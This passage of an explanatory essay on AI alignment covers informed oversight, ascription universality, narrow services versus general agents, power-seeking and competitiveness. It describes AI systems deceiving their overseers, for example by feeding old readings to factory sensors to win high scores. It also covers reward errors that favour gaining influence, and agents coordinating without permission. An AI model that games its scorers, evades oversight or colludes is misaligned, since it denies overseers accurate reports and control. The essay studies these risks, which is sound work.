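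Consider a chemistry specialist that designs coatings for wooden fences, and a fence that stands beside a stream. Coating A protects wood for 12 years and coating B for 9. Each year of protection is worth 1 point to the user, and poisoning the stream would cost 20 points. The specialist's internal calculations imply a 30 per cent chance that rain will turn A into a compound that kills fish. The expected value of A is therefore

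12 − 0.3 × 20 = 6

which is less than the 9 points for B. If the overseer believes the risk is only 2 per cent, it gives A a reward of 11.6. The specialist then learns to recommend A, and it will learn the same lesson in similar cases. The overseer makes the wrong choice here whenever it puts the risk below 15 per cent.

An overseer that refused every recommendation it didn't fully understand would have no clear class of actions to approve, because every action has some consequences it understands and others it doesn't. Christiano adds that people who reject an AI's design for a particle accelerator because they can't follow the physics permanently give up many things the AI could do for them. Developers who accept designs they can't understand would then have the more capable systems.

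The coating example involves three kinds of knowledge: chemistry (A breaks down into a certain compound), toxicology (the compound kills fish), and knowledge of the user (the user would mind). If the specialist knows only the chemistry, informed oversight in the strict sense only requires the overseer to know as much chemistry as the specialist. If neither of them knows that the compound kills fish, poisoning the stream is an honest mistake, which intent alignment doesn't rule out.

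The overseer still needs the other two kinds of knowledge to give a sensible reward, because it has to estimate U, which covers everything about the coating that matters to the user. A specialist can be a good chemist without knowing toxicology, but an overseer that ignores toxicology will teach the specialist to recommend poisonous coatings. The overseer may therefore have to be broad even though the model it trains is narrow.

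A specialist made by fine-tuning probably keeps some of its base model's knowledge of rivers and fish, and emergent misalignment could affect how it uses that knowledge. An overseer that knew only chemistry couldn't tell whether the specialist had overlooked the fish or knowingly disregarded them.

### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to say exactly what the overseer must know. He calls the required property ascription universality. Roughly, an overseer has it if people would trust its beliefs over any they could reasonably attribute to the system it oversees. The definition has four steps.

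First, we find out what the overseer believes by asking it.

Second, we ascribe beliefs to the model, which may be unable to answer questions or may answer them dishonestly. One way is to assume it has a goal and ask which beliefs would explain its behaviour. For example, we might infer from a chess program's moves that it believes a certain line of play wins for black. Another is to see how its output depends on facts. If a program prints 1 for the number 113,327 and would have printed 0 if the number were not prime, it in some sense knows that the number is prime. Christiano wants the overseer to compete with the results of every reasonable method. A method is unreasonable if the person using it, rather than the model, does the hard work of finding the answer, as when someone credits a program that always prints "yes" with knowing Fermat's last theorem.

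Third, we compare the two sets of beliefs. Christiano doesn't require the overseer to be more accurate on every question, which is impossible, because even learning a true fact moves some of one's other beliefs in the wrong direction. He uses a test of trust instead. Let E₁ stand for the overseer's expectations, E₂ for the model's and E for our own. The overseer's beliefs dominate the model's if

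E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever we learn about what each of them believes, our best estimate of X is what we expect the overseer's estimate to be.

Suppose we learn that the overseer puts the risk from coating A at 2 per cent and that the specialist's calculations imply 30 per cent. If the overseer's beliefs dominate, our estimate stays at 2 per cent. If we would raise it towards 30 per cent, perhaps because the specialist has been right about similar compounds, the overseer fails the test.

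Fourth, no fixed overseer could dominate every possible computation, so Christiano compares each computation C with its own overseer A[C], which is only slightly more powerful than C and may be able to inspect it. A family of such overseers is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

The test is demanding because it covers methods that nobody understands. A chemistry network may predict toxicity from a pattern that chemists can't explain. If the pattern has worked on past compounds, we expect it to work on new ones, so the overseer can't dismiss the pattern and has to work out everything it implies about the coating.

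Some of those implications may lie outside the specialist's own subject. Christiano imagines a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. The simulation implies a great deal about them, although it represents only atoms. To compete with beliefs about Alice and Bob, the overseer must find hypotheses that connect facts about atoms with facts about people. A chemistry specialist could likewise simulate how a compound binds to an enzyme in a fish's nerves without any concept of a fish, but the overseer would need that concept to recognise what the simulation implies. Christiano acknowledges that it is unclear whether such beliefs can reasonably be ascribed to the simulation.

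The definition also requires breadth because we have to trust the overseer over ourselves, so it must know every fact that we know. An overseer that knows only chemistry fails this standard as soon as someone asks it about anything else. Christiano thinks the dependence on a point of view comes from how he wrote the definition, and he hopes a better one will avoid it. One could judge a chemistry overseer from a point of view that includes only chemistry. But someone would then have to decide whether that view is good enough for safety, and he warns that this risks begging the question.

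In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger identified a gap in the definition. During training, a system might search for ways to deceive people and store the results in its parameters, as a printed table stores the results of a calculation. We wouldn't ascribe beliefs to a table, so the finished system could pass as honest. The overseer therefore has to match the whole training process. This matters for any specialist that learned from a broader model's answers. The specialist may contain only recommendations about coatings, and an overseer that examined only the specialist would miss the broader model's reasons for them.

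Christiano calls the definition preliminary. He also thinks that none of the practical overseers he lists, including amplified teams with tools for inspecting a network, would plausibly be universal without further ideas.

### A team of specialists as overseer

The definition applies to anything that answers questions, so the overseer could be a team. A chemist, a toxicologist, an expert on rivers and a model of the user's wishes might together know everything needed to judge a coating. The team could include a copy of the chemistry specialist, because Christiano allows an overseer to share parameters with the model it oversees. The team would then have the specialist's knowledge of chemistry from the start, although the copy might be no more likely than the original to disclose it. The team's combined knowledge would have to be broad, like the training questions under the closure condition,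 but each member's could be narrow.

The team must also correctly answer questions that involve several fields. If the fence instead stands some distance from the stream, the chemist puts the chance that the harmful compound forms at 30 per cent, and the river expert puts the chance that runoff reaches the water at 20 per cent. If these events are independent, both happen 6 per cent of the time, and coating A is worth 12 − 0.06 × 20 = 10.8 points. But if heavy rain causes both, the compound may be present every time runoff reaches the stream. In that case, the chance of harm is 20 per cent, and A is worth 8 points, less than B.

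As with the interest rate in the transport example, the team can go wrong even when each expert is right. Somebody has to ask whether the two events share a cause. A team of narrow models could therefore meet the requirement if its coordinator understands how the fields connect, which is a broad ability.

### Differential competence

An aligned system with good oversight could still be much better at some things than at others. Nguyen calls this the differential competence problem and credits Wei Dai with the argument that some combinations of abilities could be catastrophic. Her main example is that designing more destructive nuclear weapons may be easier to divide into subquestions than helping people cooperate to keep the peace. Amplification would then improve the first ability faster than the second, even if every system was trying to do what its user wanted.

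Training data could widen the gap. A weapons designer can test a component and measure the result, but few comparable tests exist for moral philosophy, or for whether a treaty will last thirty years. Nguyen also applies the argument to the judgement that intent alignment relies on. A system needs to know when to seek its user's approval, but it may have had little useful feedback on when to do so. If its technical ability grows much faster than this judgement, it will take more consequential actions without getting better at recognising which ones it should ask about first.

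Christiano treats these dangers as separate from alignment. On AXRP, he said he expects AI to accelerate everything, so the kinds of change that lead to nuclear war could take a couple of years instead of hundreds. People might then blame the AI, but he compares this to counting nuclear war as a risk of the industrial revolution. The distinction matters for deciding what alignment research should try to solve, but it doesn't make such a war less likely.

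Separate systems appear to offer a remedy, because developers can decide which to build first. They could start with systems that verify treaties and detect attacks, and build ones that design weapons later or never. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends a similar policy for technology in general, which he calls differential technological development. Under this policy, society would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. A developer of one general system has less choice about the order in which abilities emerge, since training on physics and engineering improves many of them together.

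Peacekeeping is poorly suited to a narrow system, though, because it takes knowledge of history, economics, military affairs and what particular governments fear. Designing a weapon component can be a bounded task with a measurable result, so narrow systems tend to suit weapons work better. If companies and governments simply build whichever narrow systems are easiest to train, they will probably make the imbalance between weapons and peacekeeping worse.

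Corrigibility complicates the use of AI to keep agreements. Readers of *Corrigibility* pointed out that if users can always override their AI, other parties can't trust its promises any more than they trust the users. An AI that enforces a treaty between two countries can't take correction from either country alone. One suggestion in the discussion is to make it answer to a court, but then the countries have to agree on how to set up the court.

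A decision to build protective systems first also holds only as long as other people follow it. Once a capable base model is widely available, someone else can cheaply fine-tune it for weapons research. The protective systems would then have a head start of perhaps months, unless whoever controls the base model also controls what people may train it to do.

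## Whether many narrow systems are safer than one general system

People claim other safety advantages for separate systems besides being able to choose which to build first. The engineer Eric Drexler makes the fullest case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objects to the common picture of advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own plans and rewrites itself to become more intelligent. He thinks people formed this picture by analogy with themselves, before there was much real AI to look at.

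### Drexler's AI services

In a 2018 talk, Drexler described AI systems as performing services, which are tasks done for a person in bounded time and with bounded resources. Examples include translating a page and proposing a design for an aircraft part. No single service does everything, but together they could come to cover any task, because some services can develop new ones. Different systems would handle different parts of that development, such as interpreting what a client is asking for, suggesting ways to build it, testing the result or monitoring it in use. Drexler calls the collection "comprehensive AI services", using "comprehensive" in place of the "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

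He also distinguishes learning to do a task from being able to do it. People learn a job by doing it, so the same mind learns the job and performs it. A company can instead pool the experience of a million self-driving cars, train a new driving system on it and send every car a fixed copy that learns nothing on the road. As AI takes over more of AI research, the technology could improve very quickly without any one system improving itself.

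Drexler still expects many useful products to be agents, each with a bounded job. He counts a self-driving car as an agent because it plans and acts towards a goal.

*Can you explain how you'd implement these services?* compares Drexler's arrangement to iterated amplification. At any given time, people could do whatever is possible with a tree of questions one or two levels deep, where a separate service answers each question at the bottom. In amplification, an overseer uses such a tree to train the next model, whereas Drexler's tree comes from the work of many developers, and nobody has to be in charge of all of it.

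### Reasons to seek power

Many fears about advanced AI start from the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2014. It holds that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying in existence, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Giving a system a narrow goal does not prevent this. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that a machine meant only to play the best possible chess could serve that goal by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Although the goal concerns only a board game, more resources would always help the machine pursue it.

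Drexler replies that the thesis covers goals about the future, and many services have no such goals. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. Any effort it put into gaining power would be wasted, and training that rewards both quality and efficiency tends to remove wasted effort.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the length of the job. Suppose a system does one unit of work a day, and could stop for k days to acquire more computers, after which it would do g units a day. On a job lasting T days, stopping is worthwhile if

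g(T − k) > T, or equivalently T > gk/(g − 1)

If acquiring the computers takes 30 days and doubles the system's output, it saves time on any job that would otherwise take more than 60 days. It would not save time on a translation that takes a minute. But if the system could rent more computers in ten seconds, doing so would save time on any job longer than 20 seconds, including the translation. A time limit therefore protects people only if it is short compared with the time the system needs to gain resources, so the limit on resources has to hold as well.

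Drexler's argument allows a system to know a great deal. His ideal translator understands history, chemistry and human motives, because translating well sometimes depends on them, but it only turns one string of text into another. This weakens the argument as a case for specialists. Power is as little use to a general model that translates one page at a time as it is to a specialist translator, while it would be very useful to a specialist finance system whose job is to increase a fund's value over the next thirty years. The argument favours bounded tasks, so narrow systems are safer on this account only if people give them more bounded work than they give general systems.

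Training may still give specialists some advantage. The argument assumes that a system's aims extend no further than its task, but a trained network's motives can differ from what its training rewarded. A general model that has learned to carry out month-long projects might bring aims from those projects into a one-minute translation, while a translator trained from scratch on single pages would have had no occasion to acquire them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues more broadly that training AIs to be more effective makes them more driven and more like agents, whether or not developers want this. If so, the risk grows with the difficulty of the training tasks, and a specialist trained on hard enough problems in one field would also pose it.

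### Long jobs and the people who supervise them

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepts much of Drexler's forecast. He thinks services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything, and that such services are much less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe. But he objects that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

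The dilemma is sharpest for the system that combines the services. To assemble them for unfamiliar tasks, it needs a broad understanding of the world. It may also need very long training episodes, because it has to carry out complicated plans and observe the results. It would then have broad abilities and an open-ended task, and it could use all the other services for its own ends.

Ngo expects Drexler to answer that the coordinator would itself consist of bounded services. *Reframing Superintelligence* does divide the work into tasks of limited scope and duration: consulting users, choosing systems, supplying them with resources and monitoring quality. The disagreement is then about whether a divided coordinator can do the job nearly as well as an undivided one.

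Ngo also describes how a company might gradually end up building a single general system. Its chief executive takes strategic advice from one AI and has another carry it out. Once she can no longer improve on either AI's work, the company has little reason to keep her. It then connects the two AIs and tells the combined system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

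Drexler nevertheless expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, partly because they don't want to give up their power. A battlefield commander may have to hand over tactics to a machine because it reacts faster, but strategy unfolds slowly enough for people to compare several plans.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen is much less confident that people will stay involved. He contrasts tool AIs, which only compute and inform, with agent AIs, which act. If human approval takes up a share h of the time spent on each decision, eliminating all other delays makes the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay can at most double its speed without removing them. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders.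 By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

Gwern adds that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can decide which data to study, how long to compute and what to look up will often learn more from the same effort. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool.

His distinction concerns a system's permissions and actions, and has little to do with its breadth. A share-trading program is narrow in ability, but it acts on its own all day. If Gwern is right, competition will give narrow systems wider permissions and longer jobs, even if it doesn't replace them with general ones. They would still be narrow, but they would lose the bounds that Drexler relies on.

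*Tools want to become agents* describes another way this could happen. Someone asks a planning tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anything else the person has, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the work. An accurate tool could recommend this even if it had no ambition to act. The argument applies to systems that make plans about the world, not to translation or chess programs.

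### How far tasks can be divided

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks Drexler and his critics agree more than they seem to, since they all accept that the connections between services are easier to see and control than the services' inner workings. They differ over how "lumpy" tasks are, meaning how much efficiency people lose by splitting a large task among many services. If splitting loses a lot of efficiency, each service will have a wide scope, and one with the wrong values could do great harm.

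Ngo's evidence for large lumps is his experience of writing his own essay. For most of the time he was writing, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing. He can't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. He thinks this probably also counts against iterated amplification, though less strongly, because amplification allows several layers of subquestions that no human understands. Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, points to deep learning, where systems trained as a whole have tended to beat systems assembled from designed parts.

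Even when people can divide a task, it may take longer that way. Hanson also quotes the blogger Peter McCluskey on curing cancer. Drexler would have people split the project into narrower goals, with a lot of help from AI, and check that each is compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guesses that the checks would delay a cure by between hours and months. Most people would probably accept that delay for the sake of safety, but if it lasted months, many more people would die.

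Hanson draws on the economics of firms. Companies tend to make what they have to coordinate closely with their main decisions, and to buy what they can easily specify in a contract. Hanson thinks Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end in a few enormous firms, greatly overestimated how easy such firms are to run. He suspects AI researchers make the same mistake about large unstructured software. The best learned systems already have a lot of internal structure, and he expects systems of wider scope to need more.

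The comparison may not carry over well. The costs of supervising employees and passing information up a hierarchy help keep firms small, but these costs may be much lower inside a single network. A single system can also contain specialized parts, as mixture-of-experts models show. Hanson could be right that future AI will have many parts, but those parts could all belong to one general system.

### Dangerous abilities and testing

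A specialist might also be safer because it lacks the knowledge to cause some kinds of harm. A travel assistant that has never learned about computer security can't help someone break into a network, however cleverly they phrase the request. Drexler lists several ways to limit a system without understanding how it works internally. Developers can restrict the information it receives, distil it into a model too small to hold much, train it on a focused curriculum, or return it to a saved state after each job so that it remembers nothing.

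But a single ability can be dangerous. A narrow system that only finds flaws in software would still be useful to a criminal. The pruning and fine-tuning experiments also suggest that many narrow systems retain more abilities than their developers intended. Drexler himself warns that AI services could give more power to people who mean harm.

Separation does let a company control who can use each system. It could restrict the flaw-finding system to a few vetted customers and sell the travel assistant to everyone. If one general model had both abilities, the company would have to train it to refuse dangerous requests or filter them out, and people might find ways around either. This advantage lasts only as long as customers can't rebuild what the company withheld. Drexler concedes that services able to do anything could also build the general agent he hopes to avoid, and that there is no clear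 boundary between such services and an agent. He thinks people will build one unless someone actively prevents it, but hopes that by then other services will be able to help contain it.

Narrow systems should be easier to test as well. A fixed product with a known purpose can go through long trials before anyone relies on it. Drexler's example of a useful component is a model that predicts whether people would approve of an action. Engineers can test such a model on its own by comparing its predictions with what people say. If the same ability were part of an agent with goals, the agent might have a reason to give misleading answers, and good test results would be harder to interpret.

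In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky points out that it is much easier to verify that a program does a job than to verify that it does nothing else. One can check a program that solves Rubik's cubes by running it and looking at the cubes, but this wouldn't reveal that the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Giving a system a narrow task makes it easier to check that the system does the task, but no easier to check that it does nothing else. Christiano agrees that this second problem is hard and hopes to solve it partly through informed oversight.

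Combining systems makes testing harder still. Ten specialists can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, and testing each specialist separately tests none of these groups. A company could make the work manageable by limiting which systems may exchange information and in what form. Ngo doubts that developers would keep to such limits, because he expects connections that people can understand to work less well than learned ones.

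### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Yudkowsky argues that a system of specialists could be misaligned even if every specialist passed its tests and was trying to do what its user wanted. He uses John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who speaks only English follows instructions for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole produces sensible replies in Chinese. If the replies were restaurant orders, the person inside would have no influence over what arrived, because they wouldn't know they were ordering food. In his view, an agent's alignment likewise applies only to what the agent understands, so a group that understands more than its members doesn't inherit their alignment.

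Yudkowsky's test case is a chain of agents that each work for a single day. Each starts knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asks how such a chain could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based method of training neural networks. He can see how it might happen if the agents carried out the steps of a program that none of them understood. But then they couldn't tell whether the invention was being put to good or bad use, even if each was free to break the rules when something seemed wrong.

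In his replies to the objections, Christiano agrees that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, and says he never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. In his view, misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures. He therefore wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing any, and repeat. As in a proof by induction, the conclusion holds only if every step does. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how far people can break down cognitive work, and hopes to resolve this by trying simple tasks on which they expect different results.

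Optimisation means searching many possibilities for those that score best on some measure. Suppose a gambling company uses three specialist AI systems. One writes advertisements, another sorts customers into groups, and the third decides when to send messages. All three do what the company's staff ask, and none has the goal of hurting anyone. The company then tries all 6,000 combinations of 30 advertisements, 20 groups and 10 times of day, and keeps whichever brings in the most money. The winner is a message about recovering losses, sent at two in the morning to people already in debt.

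None of the specialists selected that combination. A search that measured only revenue produced it, so by Christiano's standard the parts were acceptable but the step that combined them was not. To meet the standard, the company would need an overseer that judged whole campaigns and knew something about debt and addiction as well as advertising. In iterated amplification, the human and the assistants fill this role. When customers buy specialists from several firms and connect them as they please, there may be no such overseer, even though each firm can truthfully say that its own product is aligned. Christiano's reply therefore offers some reassurance about a team of specialists that one developer trains and oversees, but much less about an open market of services.

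Yudkowsky's point about understanding also counts more against specialists than against copies of a general model. A general model could recognise the harm and object to it if someone showed it the whole campaign, whereas the scheduling specialist may have no concept of debt. But if the company asks the general model only for the best time to send a message, the model will have no more information about the campaign than the specialist has.

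### Shared and independent failures

Alignment might also fail in one system and not in others, so it matters whether systems tend to go wrong together. A flaw in a general model is present wherever people use the model. Suppose ten services, such as a hospital, a bank and a power company, all rely on one general model, and each month there is a 1 per cent chance that some event triggers a flaw that disables all ten. Now suppose instead that each service relies on its own specialist system, unrelated to the others, with a 1 per cent chance of failing each month.

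In both cases, an average of one service fails every ten months. With specialists, there is a 9.6 per cent chance each month that at least one service fails, but almost no chance that all ten do. With the general model, failures are rarer, but each one affects all ten services. The expected harm would be the same in both cases if ten failures at once were exactly ten times as bad as one. But a hospital can cope with losing its own system more easily if the bank and the power company are still working. If harm grows with the square of the number of services that fail at once, the expected harm from the general model is about nine times as high.

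The general model is easier to repair, because engineers who find the flaw can fix it for all ten services at once. With separate specialist models, they would have to look for ten different flaws.

Independence matters even more when systems check one another's work. Drexler relies on some systems to criticise the plans that others propose. Suppose one system proposes a plan and two others review it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of missing a particular kind of danger. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in 8,000. But if one percentage point of that 5 per cent comes from a shared blind spot, all three miss the danger slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, about 80 times as often. Adding ten more reviewers with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

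Specialists share blind spots if developers fine-tune them from one base model, and they can also acquire shared blind spots from the same training text or teacher model. For example, the two Nvidia programming specialists taught by DeepSeek-V4-Flash may have picked up some of the same errors despite their very different sizes. Drexler called diversity essential to independent checks and expected separate, task-focused systems to produce it naturally. This was easier to expect in 2019, before most specialists began as copies of a few base models.

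Giving each system a different subject doesn't guarantee independent checks either, because a specialist in one field can't find mistakes in another. A company with one law system and one chemistry system needs a second chemistry system, preferably from a different base model, if it wants the chemistry checked.

### Whether a group acts as one agent

People who worry about power-seeking AI have often assumed that a set of highly intelligent systems would in effect behave like a single agent. Drexler thinks the case for this is extraordinarily weak. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, but the choices of a group of such agents need not be consistent in those ways.

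Suppose three specialists vote on transport plans A, B and C. The engineer ranks them A-B-C from best to worst, the economist B-C-A and the lawyer C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each specialist is consistent, but the group isn't maximising anything, because the plans can't be scored so that A is above B, B is above C and C is above A.

This proves that a group doesn't have to behave like one agent, but some groups still might. Developers push a team of specialists towards consistent choices when they train the specialists together and reward the team for one overall result.

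Systems could also work together against their users. Drexler gives conditions that would make such collusion easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It succeeds even when some refuse | A single refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | Their histories differ and some have opposing aims |
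| They decide repeatedly and can see one another's actions | Each decides once and most actions are hidden |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about one another's circumstances |

He argues that designers have practical reasons to choose the conditions on the right. Several competing proposals give better answers than one, and several critics catch more mistakes. Designers would also naturally use fixed copies that remember nothing between problems, and tell each copy only what it needs for its task.

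Developers can easily give up these protections for convenience. If they make every critic from the same base model, let agents keep notes between tasks and give them a shared place to leave messages, most of the left-hand column applies. Copies of one general model would be similar from the start. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had coordinated with one another without permission during an evaluation that July. The incident is a reason to doubt that isolation will hold just because a designer intended it, but these agents were not narrow specialists, which might have behaved differently.

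A group of systems can do harm without colluding. Gwern mentions navigation services such as Google Maps and Waze, which people accuse of making traffic worse in Los Angeles and elsewhere. One possible cause is Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning by one of two routes. The first route starts with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and ends with a narrow road that takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it. The second has the same kinds of road in reverse order. The drivers split evenly, so 2,000 use each narrow road and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

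The city then opens a very short link between the midpoints, so that drivers can take both narrow roads. Every navigation service now recommends that route to its user, because a narrow road takes at most 40 minutes and a wide one takes 45. When all 4,000 drivers follow it, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching, since a route with one wide road would take 85.

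Each service here is narrow and gives its user the best available advice, yet everyone arrives 15 minutes later than before. Testing the services one at a time would find nothing wrong. A single system that directed all the traffic could keep drivers off the link and bring the journey back to 65 minutes. That system could still be narrow, because it would only need to manage traffic.

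## Whether aligned systems should look like the unaligned systems they replace

A city buying a traffic system will probably choose the one that clears the roads fastest for the money, even if a safer one is available. Christiano wants aligned systems to win such comparisons, or at least come close, so his standard of success doesn't specify how broad a system should be. He wants developers to be able to build an aligned version of whatever they would have built without alignment measures.

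### Why competition matters

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano said that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem. If everyone's property were perfectly secure, cautious people could develop AI as slowly as they liked. But a country with a ten-year lead in technology would end up with more of the world's resources even without fighting anyone, so nobody can wait without falling behind. He then softened the claim, because most people want nicer things next year and many would use AI as soon as it was practical even without rivals. He guessed that without competition the problem might be about a third as large.

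He told 80,000 Hours that people could respond by agreeing not to sacrifice safety to build the most effective AI, or by making technical progress until they no longer have to choose between the two. Building competitive aligned systems is the technical approach. He doubts that the first company to build very capable AI could be selective about how it uses that AI, because he expects its competitors to have AI that is almost as good.

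Agreements and regulation are more likely to make up for a small gap than a large one. Christiano has estimated that a safe system needs to be about 90 per cent as efficient as the unsafe alternatives. Suppose a company with unaligned AI grows by 20 per cent a year, while a rival that starts at the same size uses aligned AI and grows 90 per cent as fast, or 18 per cent a year. After twenty years the first company is 1.4 times as large as the second. If the rival grew only half as fast, at 10 per cent, the first company would be 5.7 times as large.

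Buyers would accept a new kind of system if it were as capable and cheap as the old kind, so aligned AI could be competitive without resembling the systems it replaces. Christiano still expects a resemblance, because his research takes a training technique that people already use and looks for a safe version of it. The safe version should have about the same size, breadth and uses as the original, but behave differently where the original would deceive or harm people. This approach also means he doesn't have to predict whether AI will be narrow or general.

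### The unaligned benchmark

In 2018, Christiano described one such original in detail. He called it a benchmark, meaning a possibly unaligned system that aligned AI has to keep up with. Its developers train three parts at the same time:

- A predictive model learns what the system is likely to observe after each action.
- A reward function learns to predict the scores that people give to sequences of actions and predicted observations. People see the sequences that look most promising to the system.
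- A policy, which proposes actions, and a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out, learn from a tree search much like AlphaGo Zero's.

When used, the system searches for a sequence of actions that should earn a high score. Christiano thought such a system could plausibly outcompete humans decisively if its networks were very powerful.

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical factory, and people judge its plans by the predicted camera footage, sensor readings and accounts. When a tank leaks, the system could repair it, or it could feed old readings to the sensor and spend the money on something else. The dishonest plan looks slightly better by every measure they check. Christiano argues that controlling what reaches the sensors will often be easier than making the world good, because it has to satisfy far fewer constraints.

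Search makes this problem worse. If one plan in 10,000 would fool the people scoring it, a plan chosen at random would almost never do so. But a search through a million plans would find about a hundred that would, and would pick one of them if it scored highest.

People could instead score each plan by whether it leaves them in control of the factory. Christiano thinks this would fail too, since people who only feel in control may not notice that they aren't, and this gets harder to notice as the system becomes more capable.

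The policy and value function might also learn the wrong goals. Many different networks would perform well on the training examples, and some would pursue other goals in unfamiliar conditions. Errors in the reward function could add to the danger. For example, it might give a very high score to strange observations that never came up in training. The system would need a great deal of influence over its surroundings to produce those observations, so the error would reward it for gaining influence. Developers could correct the error by asking people to score the observations and then retraining, but only if they found it in time.

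An aligned version could keep most of this machinery. The table shows how amplification could change each part.

| Part | In the benchmark | In an aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | Learns from what actually happens | Much the same, but the overseer also has to find out what it knows |
| Reward function | Learns from the scores of unaided people | Learns from the scores of people assisted by copies of the model |
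| Policy and value function | Learn from a search for high scores | Same kind of networks, with extra training and checks against dangerous behaviour |

The largest change is to the reward function. In the factory, a person working alone sees only the predicted readings. With copies of the model to help, that person could ask one why the plan rewires a sensor and another what would happen to the tank. This works only if the copies can understand the plan as well as the system that produced it does. Meeting that condition is the problem of informed oversight.

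Christiano hoped for a system nearly as good as the benchmark that never does anything terrible. He listed several unsolved problems, including how to define "terrible". His leading candidate was behaviour that is not corrigible. For the aligned version to be competitive, three things would have to be true:

- The assisted overseer gives good enough feedback to train a policy as capable as the benchmark's.
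- Amplification adds little to the cost of training.
- Removing rare dangerous behaviour takes away little of the system's ability.

There is some tension between the last two. One of Christiano's ideas for improving reliability is to have several copies answer each subquestion and take the majority answer. If each copy goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three goes wrong with probability

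3p² − 2p³

For p = 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent. The improvement is large, but each subquestion takes three times as much computation to answer. The copies also come from the same model, so their mistakes won't be fully independent and the real improvement would be smaller.

### Training costs and finished products

These extra costs arise mainly during training. The finished network can be the same size as the benchmark's and run at the same speed. Hubinger therefore splits competitiveness in two. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

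A team that is a year ahead and needs four months to train an unaligned system can accept a method that takes eight months to train an aligned one. If the method took twenty months, the team would lose its lead, however good the resulting system was. The doubling of computation in the 2018 experiments would probably be acceptable by this standard, although those experiments involved only toy problems.

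Hubinger expects training by imitation to be competitive for mainly intellectual work, such as making decisions in many fields, but not for tasks that need fine motor control. He adds that a method could fail if it included a safety check that models hardly ever passed. He thinks the finished system's competitiveness depends on whether people can break hard tasks into easier ones. If some tasks require a flash of intuition that a group of people consulting one another can't reproduce, a system trained to imitate such a group won't be able to do them either.

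Developers can instead reward the model for answers the overseer approves of. People often recognise a good idea they couldn't have thought of, so a model trained this way might do better than one that imitates them. But it might also learn to produce ideas that only sound good. Hubinger points out that if such ideas take a long time to fail, the method will look more competitive than it is. A company that compared an aligned and an unaligned strategy adviser after three months might therefore learn little about which was better.

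### Whether alignment is independent of breadth

Christiano's remark that amplification is orthogonal to the form AI takes can be reconstructed as an argument with three premises:

1. Every training technique that developers use has an aligned version that costs little more.
2. Developers decide how broad to make a system by comparing cost and performance.
3. The alignment method itself doesn't require a system to be broader or narrower.

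If all three are true, alignment leaves the developers' comparisons almost unchanged, and they will build systems of the same breadth as before.

The extra cost of alignment could even be large without affecting the choice between narrow and general systems, provided it raised the cost of both by the same percentage. Suppose that covering a company's needs costs 100 million dollars with a general system and 120 million with narrow ones. If alignment adds 30 per cent to both, the costs become 130 and 156 million, and the general system is still cheaper. If it adds 30 per cent to the general system alone, the narrow systems become cheaper. The extra cost would still have to be small for aligned systems to compete with unaligned ones.

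The third premise is doubtful because even a narrow system, such as one that compares transport plans, may need a broad assistant and a broad overseer during training.

A defender of independence can reply that only this training apparatus has to be broad. The developer can sell the specialist alone, so the customer gets a narrow product that looks just like its unaligned counterpart.

This reply is right about the product, but someone still has to pay for the broad assistant used to make it. Suppose the assistant costs 400 million dollars to train and each specialist costs another 10 million. For a developer who makes 200 specialists, the assistant adds 2 million dollars, or 20 per cent, to the cost of each. For one who makes only four, it adds 100 million to each, so an aligned specialist costs eleven times as much as an unaligned one. The developer of a general system has no separate assistant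 to pay for, because the assistant is the product. On these invented figures, amplification would push small developers towards building general systems or buying specialists from larger developers.

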